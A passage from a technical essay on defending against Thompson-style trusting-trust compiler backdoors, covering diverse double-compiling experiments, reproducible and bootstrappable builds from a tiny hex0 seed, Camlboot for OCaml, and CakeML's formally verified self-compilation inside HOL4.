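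That is a good reply about accidents, but for deliberate attacks the useful evidence is who could have altered each binary and whether one person could have reached both. Two compilers with no code in common would provide little protection if the same administrator controlled the only copies.

Using cT only to check the compiler is more secure than using it for everything, because an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers together. If cT built every release of the compiler and nobody checked the result, an attacker would only have to corrupt cT. Wheeler makes this point against some earlier proposals, which used a second compiler but only changed which compiler people had to trust completely. The tester may also find cT too slow or too limited for ordinary work.

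### Trying it on real compilers

Wheeler first tested tcc, the Tiny C Compiler. He built version 0.9.20 with GCC, then used each version to build the next until he had a copy of 0.9.22 that had compiled itself. He checked this binary using GCC as the trusted compiler. Neither compiler had been subverted, but the binary produced starting from GCC did not match the one under test. Wheeler eventually traced the difference to two faults in tcc.

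One was a sign-extension defect. x86 instructions can store a constant in four bytes, or in one byte if it lies between −128 and 127. To check whether a constant fits in one byte, tcc's source converts it to a signed 8-bit number and compares the result with the original. C requires the program to restore the sign of a negative number when it widens the number again for the comparison, but version 0.9.22 of tcc failed to do this. So when tcc compiled its own source, the new compiler got the comparison wrong for small negative constants and stored them in four bytes, while the tcc that GCC had compiled stored them in one. The instructions had the same effect, but the bytes were different. The fault was already on tcc's list of known defects, though Wheeler noticed the entry only after he had tracked the fault down.

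The other fault involved constants of type "long double". Each number takes up ten bytes, but tcc set aside twelve and never filled in the last two, which held whatever the environment happened to leave there. For the constant 0.0, the tcc that GCC had compiled wrote a stray non-zero byte at the end, while the self-compiled tcc wrote zeros. No program used these bytes, but the difference made the comparison fail.

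In terms of the theorems, the sign-extension defect meant that an earlier tcc had not translated its successor's source accurately, and the unset bytes meant that tcc was not portable and deterministic. After Wheeler changed the source slightly to avoid both problems, the two sides matched exactly. This tested the procedure more than it tested whether tcc had a backdoor, because GCC had also built the first tcc in the chain, and a GCC with a suitable backdoor could have infected both sides.

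Neither compiler in the tcc test contained a backdoor, so Wheeler also tried DDC on a compiler he knew to be corrupt. Goerigk had written two small compilers for a dialect of Lisp, one correct and one incorrect, while studying how far a proof about a compiler's source can guarantee that its binary is correct. Both compiled a factorial function to the same code, and each reproduced itself from the correct source. But when they compiled a small `login` program, the code from the correct compiler returned "this is the correct login", and the code from the incorrect one returned "this is the incorrect login".

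Wheeler converted both compilers to Common Lisp, a more widely used dialect, and used an existing implementation, GNU Clisp, as cT. The resulting stage2 was identical to the correct compiler and differed from the corrupt one. A line-by-line comparison showed about 270 extra lines in the corrupt compiler, including a copy of the compiler's source and code that checked for `login`. A compiler has no legitimate reason to check for `login`, so the cause was obvious. Large compilers produce far less readable output, so diagnosis may not always be this quick.

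Wheeler used GCC to test whether the method worked on a large compiler. He and a colleague, Aaron Hatcher, originally wanted to check the GCC binary that came with Fedora, a version of Linux. They could not reproduce it even by following the official build process, because Fedora had not recorded everything that went into the build. So Wheeler built his own copy of GCC 3.0.4 and used Intel's C compiler as cT. He chose this old version partly because Intel's compiler could not easily compile several newer ones.

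Three obstacles remained:

- The build process wrote the full path of the working directory into the compiler, so both sides had to use the same path.
- The build instructions used an obsolete form of a command called `tail`, which newer systems misinterpreted.
- GCC did not fully rebuild itself. It copied an internal library, libiberty, from one stage of the build to the next without recompiling it. The finished compiler was therefore a mixture of code from two different compilers, contrary to what the documentation said.

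The libiberty problem took a very long time to find. After Wheeler corrected the build process, DDC reproduced all seven of the compiler's files bit for bit, including the 6,247,750-byte main program.

A match like this is strong evidence, because two files of that size will not agree by chance. A mismatch is much weaker evidence of an attack, since both honest C compilers failed the check at first, for ordinary reasons that took great effort to find. People who see many such false alarms may stop investigating them, which an attacker could exploit.

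These tests show that DDC is practical and can catch a real, if small, trusting-trust attack. They do not show that any compiler people had been downloading was free of such attacks, because Wheeler built both C binaries himself for the tests.

### Why the comparison needs deterministic builds

No procedure can decide in every case whether two programs behave alike, because the programs could run the procedure on themselves and then act contrary to its answer. No gate can judge every update correctly for much the same reason. Comparing two compilers' bytes is easy, and it is safe because identical files in identical environments behave the same way. But it works only if an honest build always gives the same bytes, since even a harmless difference makes the comparison fail.

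The compiler that sP describes must meet this requirement when it compiles sA, but cT need not, because its own bytes are never compared. Wheeler adds that the hardware may be unpredictable. For example, a compiler may run several threads in varying order, as long as the order does not affect the output. If a compiler makes random choices, the tester can usually fix the random seed.

Software projects have their own reasons to make builds reproducible. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (Drexel, Hänggi and Méndez Veiga, 2025) defines a build as reproducible if everyone who uses the same source, tools and other dependencies gets bit-for-bit identical results, whatever environment they build in. In the 1990s the company Cygnus achieved this for the GNU tools it supported, including GCC, but its work became publicly known only about 25 years later.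 Bitcoin's main program became reproducible in 2011, so that users could check that nobody had altered it to steal their money. The privacy-focused Tor Browser followed in 2013. These two projects prompted developers of Debian, a large Linux distribution, to attempt the same for thousands of packages.

The usual obstacles to reproducible builds resemble those Wheeler encountered. In November 2023, Drexel and colleagues counted 422 documented problems, of which 127 involved timestamps, 71 involved randomness and 68 involved file paths. At that date, 95.2 per cent of packages in Debian's then-current release for ordinary PCs were reproducible, compared with 75.8 per cent in Arch Linux.

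Drexel and colleagues also set up a server that continually downloads Arch packages, rebuilds them and reports whether the results match. They used it to find a security-relevant packaging fault in 16 packages related to Certbot, a tool that installs security certificates on websites. They also found why fwupd, which updates the software inside devices, was not reproducible, and submitted a fix. They consider independent rebuilders like this too scarce, and most existing ones belong to the same project.

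Making every package reproducible would not rule out a trusting-trust attack, because everyone rebuilds with the same compiler. DDC changes the compiler and checks that the final binary stays the same. If DDC has shown that a compiler binary corresponds to source code with no backdoor, people who reproduce a package with that compiler have good reason to think the package corresponds to its source too, as long as the other build tools are sound.

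Few users will run DDC themselves. Wheeler suggests that organisations could run it on important compilers and publish cryptographic hashes (short fingerprints) of the files that pass. Users could then check their own copies against these hashes. They would have to trust the organisations, but they could consult several, and anyone with the source could repeat the test.

### Certifying one compilation at a time

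A 2025 proposal would certify each compilation separately using Gödel numbers, the logician Kurt Gödel's way of encoding a whole text as a single, usually enormous, number. Fixed rules would derive one number from the source and another from the binary, and the binary would pass if the numbers matched.

This would not require a second compiler, and it could apply to any program that the compiler handles. Diverse double-compiling (DDC) checks only the compiler's own binary, and people must then rely on that compiler for everything else. However, comparing the numbers can detect only differences that the rules take into account. Someone has to show that two texts with the same number do the same thing, which is harder when an optimising compiler has moved or removed instructions. DDC avoids this problem because it checks whether two binaries are equal, which doesn't require interpreting their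 bytes.

The certificate also has its own trusted base, because a program has to calculate the numbers and some compiler had to build that program. If the rules are simple enough, people might be able to check the program by hand or write several versions of it. Trust would then again depend on the program being small enough to read or on the versions being independent.

### When a match is not enough

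DDC checks only that a compiler's executable corresponds to its source, so a compiler would pass even if its source contained a backdoor like the one in InterBase. Wheeler gives the example of Microsoft's Visual Studio 2015 Update 2. In 2016, people discovered that it was adding calls to a data-collection service to the programs it compiled. DDC would not typically catch this. Its benefit is that reviewers can look for such behaviour in the source, where they are used to working, rather than in machine code.

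The reviewers have to read the parent's source as well. Suppose an attacker puts the triggers into one version of the source, s⁺, and removes them from the next version, s. Wheeler calls this a pop-up attack. If the tester takes s⁺ as the parent source and reads only s, DDC gives the wrong impression:

```
stage1 = c(s⁺, cT)       (works like T)
stage2 = c(s, stage1)    = h(s⁺) = T
```

The result matches the infected binary. The main theorem still holds, because it assumes that the compiler described by sP translates sA accurately, and s⁺ does not describe such a compiler. Wheeler advises examining every change to the source and running DDC on each release before anyone uses it to build another.

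Finding a suitable cT can also be difficult. Some languages have only one compiler, and a compiler's source may rely on features that no other compiler supports. A tester can adapt an existing compiler or write a simple new one, as Courant and colleagues did for OCaml with Camlboot. This may take a lot of work, although the new compiler only needs to compile one program.

The most serious limit comes from tools that both builds share. In the GCC test, Wheeler treated the assembler and linker, which turn the compiler's output into a finished program, as outside the compiler. If one of them had added the same backdoor to stage2 and cA, the files would still have matched. The infected `strip` from the last section would escape detection this way if both builds used it. The main theorem would not apply, because the full process that turned sP into stage1 would no longer be an accurate translation.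 The operating system could also defeat the check by showing the comparison program a clean copy of cA and running a different one.

Wheeler's remedy is to treat more of the system as part of the compiler. The tester can include the assembler, the linker, the libraries and even the operating system in cA, put all their source code in sA, and run the test on a separate machine. He thinks the method could in principle extend to chips, but it is hard to establish that two chips are equal, and manufacturers often keep the necessary designs secret. Each extension removes a place where a shared backdoor could hide, but it also gives reviewers more source to read and requires a second set of tools that can build all of it. That second set also starts from ready-made binaries, which are usually far too large for anyone to read.

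## Building everything from a seed small enough to read

Diverse double-compiling keeps the ready-made binaries and checks whether two of them produce different results. Another approach replaces them with a chain of builds that starts from a binary of a few hundred bytes, small enough for someone to read in full. If everything after that is built from source code, any backdoor there must be in text that people can also read.

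Volunteers in the Bootstrappable Builds project have worked since 2016 on building software from a seed small enough to read. One of the most advanced results is in GNU Guix, a Linux distribution that records exactly which programs go into each build. *The Full-Source Bootstrap*, a chapter of the Guix manual, puts the old bootstrap seed at about 250 MB, including GCC, a shell and the standard C library, and calls auditing it next to impossible. The developers halved the seed twice, to about 60 MB. Janneke Nieuwenhuizen (2023) then announced in *The Full-Source Bootstrap* that a 357-byte program had replaced all but one of the remaining binaries.

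### What the 357 bytes do

The seed is a program called hex0. It reads a text file of hexadecimal digits, skips any comments, and writes one byte for each pair of digits. For example, it turns the digits `58` into the byte `0x58`, which an x86 processor treats as an instruction to take a value off the stack.

The source of hex0 is a hex0 file that lists the program's bytes as pairs of hexadecimal digits, with comments explaining them. When the seed processes this file, it produces a copy of itself. Two ordinary Unix commands can do the same conversion, and a person could do it by hand. Checking that a binary matches its source is very hard for a normal compiler, but here it only requires comparing 357 pairs of digits with 357 bytes. This is why GNU Guix counts the seed as source code. The reader still has to understand machine code, but only those 357 bytes.

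### From digits to GCC

Writing programs in hex0 is tedious, mainly because of jumps. A program often has to skip ahead to another instruction, and in hex0 the programmer must count the bytes in between. Anyone who later inserts an instruction has to count again. Each of the next few tools removes some of this work. live-bootstrap's *parts.rst*, the step list of a related project that uses the same early tools, shows the same jump in four languages:

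```
hex0   74 14                   jump 20 bytes ahead if equal
hex1   0F84 %b                 jump to the place labelled b
hex2   74 !loop_options_done   jump to a place with a longer name
M0     je %loop_options_done   use a name for the instruction too
```

The main steps up to GCC are:

| Program | Language of its source | What it can translate or run |
|---|---|---|
| hex0 | hex0 | pairs of digits |
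| hex1 | hex0 | digits and one-character labels |
| hex2 | hex1 | digits and labels of any length |
| M0 | hex2 | named instructions |
| cc_x86 | M0 | a small part of C |
| M2-Planet | C | a larger part of C |
| GNU Mes | C and Scheme | Scheme programs, including a C compiler |
| TinyCC (tcc) | C | nearly all of standard C |
| GCC | C, later C++ | C, C++ and other languages |

The compiler cc_x86 has to build only one C program, M2-Planet. M2-Planet then builds GNU Mes, a Scheme interpreter. An interpreter runs a program without first translating it into a binary. Mes is about 5,000 lines of simple C, and it runs MesCC, a C compiler written in Scheme.

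MesCC can compile a modified version of tcc, the small compiler in which Wheeler found the sign-extension defect. In live-bootstrap, tcc then recompiles itself three times to gain features such as floating-point numbers. In Guix, tcc leads to GCC 2.95.3, and further steps lead to GCC 4.9.4, which builds newer tools.

The chain has to pass through old software versions because newer ones need more tools to build. Janneke points out that GCC has required a C++ compiler since version 4.8 (2013), and that the GNU C library has required Python since 2018. In *Show HN* (2025), an online discussion of a new C compiler for live-bootstrap, one participant counted 181 steps in that project's list, and another said the first 19 make up the lowest part of the chain.

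### Why a hidden fault has to reappear in the source

In Wheeler's notation, we can write e₀ for the seed and s₁, s₂, …, sₙ for the source texts:

```
e₁ = c(s₁, e₀)
e₂ = c(s₂, e₁)
...
eₙ = c(sₙ, eₙ₋₁)
```

If the machine works correctly and adds nothing, the seed and the source texts determine the final binary. An ordinary compiler also comes from a series of earlier binaries and sources, but the early ones may be lost, and nobody rebuilds the compiler from the beginning.

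In the `\v` example, someone who starts from the seed can't compile the later source until some compiler understands `\v`, so they must put the missing number 11 back into a text. Thompson's backdoor would also have to be put back into a text, because an honest chain turns the clean source s into the honest compiler A and can produce the infected T only if one of the texts contains the triggers. The attack that begins with an infected `strip` in the NixOS seed couldn't begin either, since the chain would build `strip` from source.

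This argument is useful only if people can read the texts, but many source packages include files that nobody wrote by hand. A typical example is a parser, the part of a program that works out the structure of its input. Developers often use a tool to generate it from a short description, then ship the long result. live-bootstrap deletes such files and regenerates them. Its developers criticise Guix for using many files that they consider impossible to audit.

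The stricter rule creates more work. Perl ships with files that only Perl can generate. Live-bootstrap therefore starts with Perl 5.000, which has the fewest such files, and replaces the two remaining Perl scripts with scripts in another language. It then builds four later versions, one after another, to reach Perl 5.6.2. Getting to Python 3.11 takes eight versions of Python, starting with 2.0.1.

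### Rebuilding OCaml

A C compiler is not enough to bootstrap a language whose compiler is written in that same language. Courant, Lepiller and Scherer describe two ways to handle such languages, which they call archaeology and tailored implementation.

Archaeology means finding old software that can still start the chain. Guix builds Java this way, beginning with Jikes, an abandoned Java compiler written in C++. A tailored implementation is a new program that only has to be good enough to build the real compiler. Rust's bootstrap relies on mrustc, a partial Rust compiler written in C++. In 2022, Courant and colleagues reported that mrustc could build Rust 1.39, which could build 1.40, and so on up to 1.56, with each version taking about three hours.

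Their own project, Camlboot, is a tailored implementation for OCaml 4.07. It has two main parts. One is an OCaml interpreter of about 3,000 lines, which they wrote in a small subset of OCaml. The other is a compiler for that subset, about 3,300 lines of Scheme. The build works like this:

1. The Scheme compiler translates the interpreter into bytecode, which are instructions for a simple virtual machine that comes with OCaml.
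2. The interpreter runs the source of the official OCaml compiler, so nobody needs a binary of that compiler.
3. The official compiler, running in this slow way, compiles the interpreter into machine code. The faster interpreter then runs the official compiler again to build a proper OCaml compiler.
4. This new compiler builds fresh copies of the bootstrap binaries that OCaml's developers distribute.

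The last step allows a direct comparison. Courant and colleagues used the official bootstrap binary to rebuild OCaml in the normal way, and the result was bit-for-bit identical to Camlboot's version. This is diverse double-compiling with Camlboot as the second compiler.

Camlboot's developers describe the match as proof that the official binary contains no trusting-trust attack. That is slightly too strong, because Camlboot starts from prebuilt copies of GCC and the Scheme implementation Guile. GCC also builds the virtual machine on both sides of the comparison. A matching backdoor in one of these tools seems very unlikely, but the comparison does not rule it out. In principle, a full-source chain could supply both tools, and live-bootstrap does build them.

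Not counting earlier designs that the team abandoned, Camlboot took less than two months of one person's work, split about equally between its two parts. The team saved effort by leaving out type checking, which catches operations on the wrong kind of data. A correct OCaml program behaves the same without this check, and the team could assume that the official compiler's source would pass it.

Bootstrapping with Camlboot is slow. In one test, the official compiler ran 27,500 times slower on Camlboot's interpreter than as a normal binary. The first complete plan took about 30 hours. Compiling the interpreter early and running several jobs at once reduced this to just under four hours, compared with 1 minute 42 seconds for a normal OCaml build. Four hours is acceptable for a check that people run occasionally.

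Keeping up with new releases has been harder. Since version 4.08, OCaml has used a parser generator written in OCaml, which adds another circular dependency. In *Compiler reproducibility and OCaml*, a forum discussion, one of Camlboot's developers says that 4.07 is still the version known to work well and that support for newer ones is mostly unfinished. The evidence about OCaml's binary therefore covers a release from 2018, and people who build CompCert with a current OCaml compiler cannot rely on it directly.

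### How far the projects have got

In 2023, Guix had one large binary left, a copy of Guile of about 25 MB that runs the first builds. GNU Guix's *IRC channel logs* (2026) show a user measuring the size of this bootstrap Guile in February 2026, so the developers had not yet removed it. Guile only runs the scripts that compile the early tools, but a corrupted copy could still alter the files it handles. For readers concerned about that risk, the relevant reduction is tenfold, from the original 250 MB to 25 MB, not to 357 bytes.

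The 2023 announcement described a graph of more than 22,000 packages rooted in the small seed. Some of these packages also need other ready-made binaries. An important example is GHC, the main Haskell compiler. Courant and colleagues reported in 2022 that nobody had managed to build it from source alone.

Developers have also made progress with other languages. The developer behind hacktivis.me had written that building Mono, a free version of Microsoft's .NET software, purely from source was nearly impossible, but added in November 2024 that someone had done it on Guix. According to Linuxiac's *GNU Guix 1.5 Brings Plasma 6.5, GNOME 46, Rootless Mode, and More*, the 2026 release includes this work and a similar way to build the language Zig.

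The full chain in Guix was available only for x86 processors when it appeared, and the manual lists ARM as work in progress. Relying on old compilers causes a problem for RISC-V, a newer processor design. GCC 2.95.3 is too old to support it, and the first GCC that supports it needs a C++ compiler to build. Developers therefore had to add RISC-V support to an older GCC that a simple C compiler could build.

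Most distributions have not gone this far. Malka and colleagues reported in 2026 that NixOS still starts from about twenty ready-made programs, including a C compiler. ArchWiki presents a chain starting from Mes as a roadmap for Arch Linux, although that page may be out of date. The Guix manual describes a seed of ready-made compilers and tools as traditional for Linux distributions.

### What people still have to trust

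The seed can't run by itself. In Guix, it runs on an existing Linux kernel, the part of the operating system that loads programs and controls their access to files. A malicious kernel could change a binary as soon as a build step writes it.

live-bootstrap tries to remove this dependency as well. By default, the computer starts a tiny program that compiles a minimal kernel from hex0 source. This kernel runs the build as far as tcc. The build then produces Fiwix, a simplified clone of an early version of Linux, and Fiwix runs the build until it can produce and start Linux itself. With this option, no ready-made Linux kernel runs during the build.

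But somebody first needs a working computer to put the seed and the source files on a disk. live-bootstrap calls this an unsolved problem. Preparing the disk on several unrelated machines and comparing the results would make tampering harder, for the same reasons a second compiler does.

The hardware also remains in the trusted base. The computer's built-in firmware loads the first program, and the processor determines what each byte does. A processor with a backdoor could subvert a chain of clean programs, and reading their source code would not reveal it.

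The approach also depends on readers. A small seed makes an audit possible, but someone has to carry it out, and not just for the first 357 bytes. A contributor to the OCaml discussion likewise pointed out that people can trust Camlboot only if someone takes the time to audit it. Some auditing has been done on live-bootstrap. A participant in *Show HN* had reviewed its lowest 19 steps, given a talk about them in 2025 and started work on improvements. That is encouraging, but these are the easiest steps to read in full, and GCC, at the other end of the chain, is far too large for one person to read closely.

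An attacker who can no longer hide a backdoor in an old binary may try to hide it in one of these large sources. The defender is still better off, because many people can share the work of reading source code, and a suspicious passage stays there for others to examine.

### Why readable code can still be wrong

Even a complete audit would not show that the final compiler is correct. Auditors can miss mistakes, and the intermediate tools in these chains contain some. For example, live-bootstrap rebuilds its C library partly because the first copy handles floating-point numbers incorrectly. An early build of `make`, the program that organises later builds, crashes at random, and one version of a parser generator crashes while building Perl.

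Mistakes that don't cause a crash are harder to notice. If one of the texts contained the mistyped 12 from the `\v` example, a full rebuild from the seed would reproduce it. A reader could find the number in the text, but would have to know that the vertical tab is character 11 to see that it was wrong.

Drexel and colleagues therefore argue for combining reproducible and bootstrappable builds with regular, independent audits of the source. An audit can find faults but cannot establish that none remain in a program as large as a compiler. Ruling them out would require a precise statement of what the compiler should do and a proof that its binary does it. The Metamath Zero project aims to build a proof checker that can verify its own machine code in this way, with a very small trusted base.

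## How CakeML was compiled by itself inside a theorem prover

Compiler correctness proofs are usually about the compiler's source code. Around 2000, Goerigk showed in *Compiler Verification Revisited* that such a proof can hold while the compiler's binary is corrupt. He modelled Thompson's attack in ACL2, a Lisp-based theorem prover, with two small compilers that Wheeler later used to test diverse double-compiling. The corrupt one, T, passes the bootstrap test but miscompiles `login`.

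Proving the clean source correct does not change how T behaves. The proof covers only binaries that do what the source specifies, and T does not. Würthinger (2006) repeated the exercise in *Formal Compiler Verification with ACL2*, proving a compiler correct at source level and showing that its binary could still pass the bootstrap test and produce harmful output for one specific input.

In the workshop slides for *Proving Preservation of Partial Correctness with ACL2*, Goerigk (2000) divided correct compilation into three steps: specifying the translation correctly, writing a program that carries it out, and turning that program into correct machine code. Compiler proofs had mostly dealt with the first two steps. A trusting-trust attack enters at the third, when an existing compiler produces the machine code, so a proof meant to rule out the attack has to cover the machine code.

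CakeML is a programming language, a large subset of Standard ML, and its compiler has the same name. In *CakeML* (2014), Kumar, Myreen and colleagues reported what they believed was the first bootstrapping of a formally verified compiler. They ran the compiler on its own source code inside the theorem prover HOL4, so that each step of the run was also a step in a proof. Kumar's *Self-compilation and self-verification* (2016) calls this method proof-grounded bootstrapping.

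### A compiler written as a mathematical function

In higher-order logic (HOL), people define functions by equations. The factorial function, for example, needs two:

```
fac 0       = 1
fac (n + 1) = (n + 1) × fac n
```

CakeML's developers wrote their compiler as a mathematical function, `compile`, that takes a program and returns either a list of bytes or an error. This function is not yet a program that a computer can load and run.

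A theorem about `compile` needs a semantics, or definition of what programs do, for both CakeML and machine code. In CakeML's semantics, a program terminates after a finite list of inputs and outputs, runs forever, or fails by doing something meaningless, such as adding a number to a function. The developers also proved that a program that passes the type checker never fails in this way.

The natural way to define what programs do is to write an interpreter for them in the logic, but functions in HOL must always return a result, and some programs run forever. The developers therefore gave the interpreter a clock, a number that goes down by one at each function call. If the clock reaches zero, the interpreter stops and reports a timeout. A program runs forever if it times out for every starting value of the clock.

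The clock also makes it easy to prove that compilation preserves non-termination. A source program that runs forever times out for every clock value. In the 2014 compiler, the compiled code counts down at the same points as the source, so it times out for every value too. The compiled code must therefore also run forever, because if it stopped after 500 ticks, it would finish without a timeout when started with the clock at 501. The clock exists only in the proof, so the real machine code contains no instructions for it.

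The proof about `compile` is made up of many smaller ones. *The Verified CakeML Compiler Backend* (Tan, Myreen and colleagues, 2019) describes a later version of the compiler that passes each program through 12 intermediate languages. Each language lacks some convenience of the one before or adds some detail of the machine. The early passes remove modules and pattern matching. Later ones decide how data is laid out in memory and which values stay in the processor's registers. For most passes, the developers proved that a program behaves exactly the same before and after, so these proofs can be chained together.

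They could not prove this for every pass. CakeML's semantics has no notion of running out of memory, but real machines do run out. So the overall theorem allows one kind of difference:

> For every well-typed program p, if `compile` turns p into the bytes b, then b either behaves exactly as p does, or does so until it stops with an out-of-memory error.

This theorem would be true even of a useless compiler whose output always ran out of memory at once. Tan and colleagues acknowledge this and say that users can rule it out with simple experiments. When they cut the memory for data from 1,000 MB to 10 MB, three of their 16 benchmark programs ran out. The theorem also guarantees nothing when `compile` returns an error, which can happen if a jump is too long for the processor's instruction format. All 16 benchmarks compiled for every processor, so in practice these errors are rare.

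### Turning the function into a program

`compile` cannot be applied directly to itself, because it is a function in the logic and accepts only CakeML programs. Someone first has to write a CakeML program that computes the same function, and then prove that it does.

A tool reads the equations that define a HOL function, writes a corresponding CakeML program, and has HOL4 prove a certificate theorem stating that the program computes the function. Kumar reports that the tool produced 247 declarations for the core of the first compiler. The tool does not have to be trusted, because only HOL4's kernel can create the certificate theorem, and the proof fails if the program is wrong.

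The x86 encoder provides an example of what this protects against. It has to decide whether a constant lies between −128 and 127 and so fits into a single byte. tcc, the small C compiler that Wheeler tested, got the same decision wrong. The HOL definition extracts the last eight bits of the constant with an operation that CakeML doesn't have. The developers supplied another formula, which masks the number with 255 and then converts it, and they had to prove in HOL4 that the two formulas always agree before the tool could use it.

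A mathematical function also can't read a file or print anything, so the developers wrote a short CakeML program around the translated function. The program reads the source text from standard input, calls the compiler and prints the result. They proved that this complete program, P, always terminates and prints exactly what the HOL function specifies.

### Running the compiler by inference

HOL4 can calculate the value of a function by replacing terms with equal terms until nothing is left to replace. The toy compiler for sums from the first section makes a convenient example. Given its definition, HOL4 could derive:

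```
compile (2 + 3) = compile 2, compile 3, "add"
                = "push 2", "push 3", "add"
```

Each replacement is a logical inference that goes through the kernel, so the result is a theorem about what the compiler returns for this input, rather than just a record of the instructions a computer once printed.

CakeML's developers did the same with their real compiler, using P as its input. The result is a theorem of the form `compile(P) = B`, where B is the compiler's machine code, written out in full as a list of bytes.

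Running a program inside a theorem prover is extremely slow. For the later compiler, Tan and colleagues report about 9 hours for the translation into CakeML and between 24 and 30 hours for the evaluation. Even these times required several shortcuts, including that HOL4 processes separate functions in parallel and reuses its encodings of common instructions.

One shortcut concerns register allocation, the choice of which values share a register. The full algorithm was too slow to evaluate by inference, so an ordinary program outside the logic proposes an allocation, and a checking function inside the logic tests whether it is valid. The compiler uses the proposal if it passes and otherwise falls back on its own verified algorithm. Because the proof covers the check, a wrong or malicious outside program can waste time but cannot make the final theorem false.

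In the Verifix project, Goerigk and Hoffmann instead bootstrapped a compiler in several stages outside the theorem prover, and people then reviewed the resulting machine code by hand. According to Kumar, they thought it risky to trust a run inside a prover. Kumar considers such a run much more trustworthy than an outside run with a manual review, and suggests that the provers of the time may not have been able to run programs efficiently while still checking every step with a small kernel. His argument is convincing for a compiler the size of CakeML, since nobody could review that much machine code line by line, but his approach relies on the prover more heavily than Verifix did.

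### The theorem about the bytes

The bootstrap combines three theorems. In simplified form, they are:

```
(1) For every well-typed program p:
    if compile(p) = b, then b behaves like p,
    or like p up to an out-of-memory error.

(2) P, given any input x, prints compile(x) and terminates.

(3) compile(P) = B.
```

Line (1) holds for every program, so it holds for P. By (3), the bytes that `compile` makes from P are B, which means that B behaves like P, apart from possibly running out of memory. By (2), P prints compile(x). Together, the lines give:

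```
B, given any input x, prints compile(x) and terminates,
or prints some initial part of compile(x) and then stops
with an out-of-memory error.
```

Tan and colleagues state the conclusion in terms of sets of behaviours. With the technical parameters left out, it looks like this:

```
machine_sem(B, x) ⊆ extend_with_resource_limit { Terminate Success io }
where io is reading x and printing compile(x)
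```

The left side is the set of everything the machine might do when it runs B on x. The set in braces contains only the successful run. The function around it adds every run that begins the same way but stops because memory has run out. No run in the enlarged set goes on forever, so the theorem excludes a compiler that hangs. It also excludes one that prints wrong bytes, such as Thompson's, because a machine running T on the source of `login` would print something other than compile(login), and that run is not in the set.

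The simplification omits a difference between two versions of `compile`. The version that HOL4 evaluated in line (3) starts from a syntax tree, because the translation tool produces P in that form. The version inside P also includes a parser and a type checker, both of which the developers verified.

The same method wouldn't easily work for CompCert, the verified C compiler. CompCert is written mainly in Coq's language but compiles C, so it can't compile itself. Kumar thinks a tool for translating Coq functions into C with a proof might be possible, but Coq's language and C differ much more than HOL and CakeML do.

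### From the first system to the later compiler

The 2014 system was a read-eval-print loop (REPL), which compiles and runs each declaration the user types, prints the result and waits for the next. Its theorem has to cover programs that never finish, because the user may type one. It states that the machine either terminates with output that the semantics allows, runs forever after printing what the semantics allows, or stops with an out-of-memory error.

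Bootstrapping produced only part of this system. The compiler translated programs into bytecode, a list of simple instructions, and a separate piece turned the bytecode into x86-64 machine code. The developers verified that piece by hand, along with the garbage collector, which reclaims memory a program no longer uses, and the code for very large integers. In Tan and colleagues' version, the entire compiler compiles itself to machine code.

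Compiled programs also became faster. The first system ran a Fibonacci program 2.2 times as fast as OCaml's interpreter, but was slower than the interpreter on the other three small tests and much slower than compiled OCaml on all four. The later compiler came relatively close to established ML compilers on small purely functional programs, and was the fastest on two Fibonacci benchmarks when all the compilers used integers of unlimited size. It did worse on programs that rely on arrays and other mutable data. It produces code for x86-64, ARMv6, ARMv8, MIPS-64 and RISC-V processors.

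All of this took a lot of work. Kumar counted roughly 100,000 lines in the project's repository at the time of his dissertation, including definitions and proof tools, and Tan and colleagues give about the same figure for the proof scripts of the later compiler. The bootstrap also has to run again when the compiler changes. In an undated CakeML build log, the translation step took just over 8 hours and 42 GB of memory, and the compilation step for x86-64 then failed. This is a safe way to fail because HOL4 then has no theorem about the new bytes.

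Myreen also wanted a version that people could study without working through all this, so in 2021 he published a small compiler for a simple language, which he verified and bootstrapped inside HOL4 in a similar way. It is far less useful for writing software, but it shows that most of CakeML's bulk comes from its realistic language and optimisations, not from the bootstrapping.

Other projects now build on the compiler, which by 2025 could produce code for six kinds of processor. Pancake is a language for writing device drivers, the programs through which an operating system controls hardware. According to *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025), Pancake's compiler adds new early passes and then reuses CakeML's later ones and many of their proofs. *Baking for Dafny* (2025) presents a CakeML backend for Dafny, a language with a built-in program verifier. Dafny users already prove properties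 of their source code, but they have the problem Goerigk described, that such proofs are of limited value if an unverified compiler produces the binary.

### Compiling at run time and proving the processor

A compiler theorem holds only under certain conditions. For example, the compiled bytes must be in the right place in memory, and certain registers must hold the right addresses when the program starts. If the compiler is a standalone program, its users have to ensure this for every program they compile. Kumar instead packages the compiler inside a larger verified program that loads and runs the output itself. The larger program meets the conditions by construction, so users only have to start that one program correctly.

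The proof for CakeML's 2014 read-eval-print loop (REPL) uses an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after each round of the loop. The invariant relates the user's definitions so far, according to the language's semantics, to the compiler's records and the contents of memory. The theorem therefore covers any number of compilations in one session.

Tan and colleagues had not yet rebuilt the REPL for their new compiler. The developers later added a language primitive called Eval, which lets a running CakeML program compile and immediately run new code. Old and new code can call each other and share data. This is useful for LCF-style theorem provers, whose users write new proof-search code while the prover is running.

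The project has also extended its proofs to hardware. An ordinary theorem about machine code assumes that the processor matches a formal model of its instructions. In 2019 the developers connected the compiler to a processor design called Silver, whose circuits they had proved to implement its instructions. *Metamath Zero* (2019) notes that the design can run on an FPGA, a chip with configurable circuits. *The CakeML Project's Quest for Ever Stronger Correctness Theorems* (Myreen, 2021) describes some of the project's programs as correct down to the underlying hardware. Users of such a program no longer have to assume that the circuit design matches the instruction model, but they still rely on the chip and the tools that configure it. Most people run CakeML on ordinary processors, to which the Silver proof doesn't apply.

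### What the guarantee still rests on

No other compiler had to translate the bootstrapped CakeML compiler, so its trusted base is much smaller than CompCert's in that respect. Users must still trust other components.

- **The semantics of CakeML.** If it differs from what programmers think the language means, the compiler can faithfully produce code that they did not intend. Kumar and colleagues note that this risk disappears for programs that people write as HOL functions and translate with the proof-producing tool. The proof then runs from the HOL function to the machine code, and the semantics is only an intermediate step.
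- **The model of the processor.** The x86-64 model that Kumar describes covers only some of the instructions available to ordinary programs, and it treats memory as one flat space, without the virtual memory that real operating systems provide. It needs to be accurate only for the instructions that the compiler actually produces, and it descends from a 32-bit model that other researchers had tested against real processors.
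- **The start-up code.** In 2014 this was a C program of about 30 lines, which allocated memory and jumped to the verified bytes. The later version uses a short assembly wrapper. The developers have not verified the wrapper, because that would require a formal account of how a linker combines pieces of a program into one file.
- **The operating system and hardware that run the compiler.** The later theorem lets the operating system interrupt the program between any two instructions, but assumes that it never changes the program's own memory.
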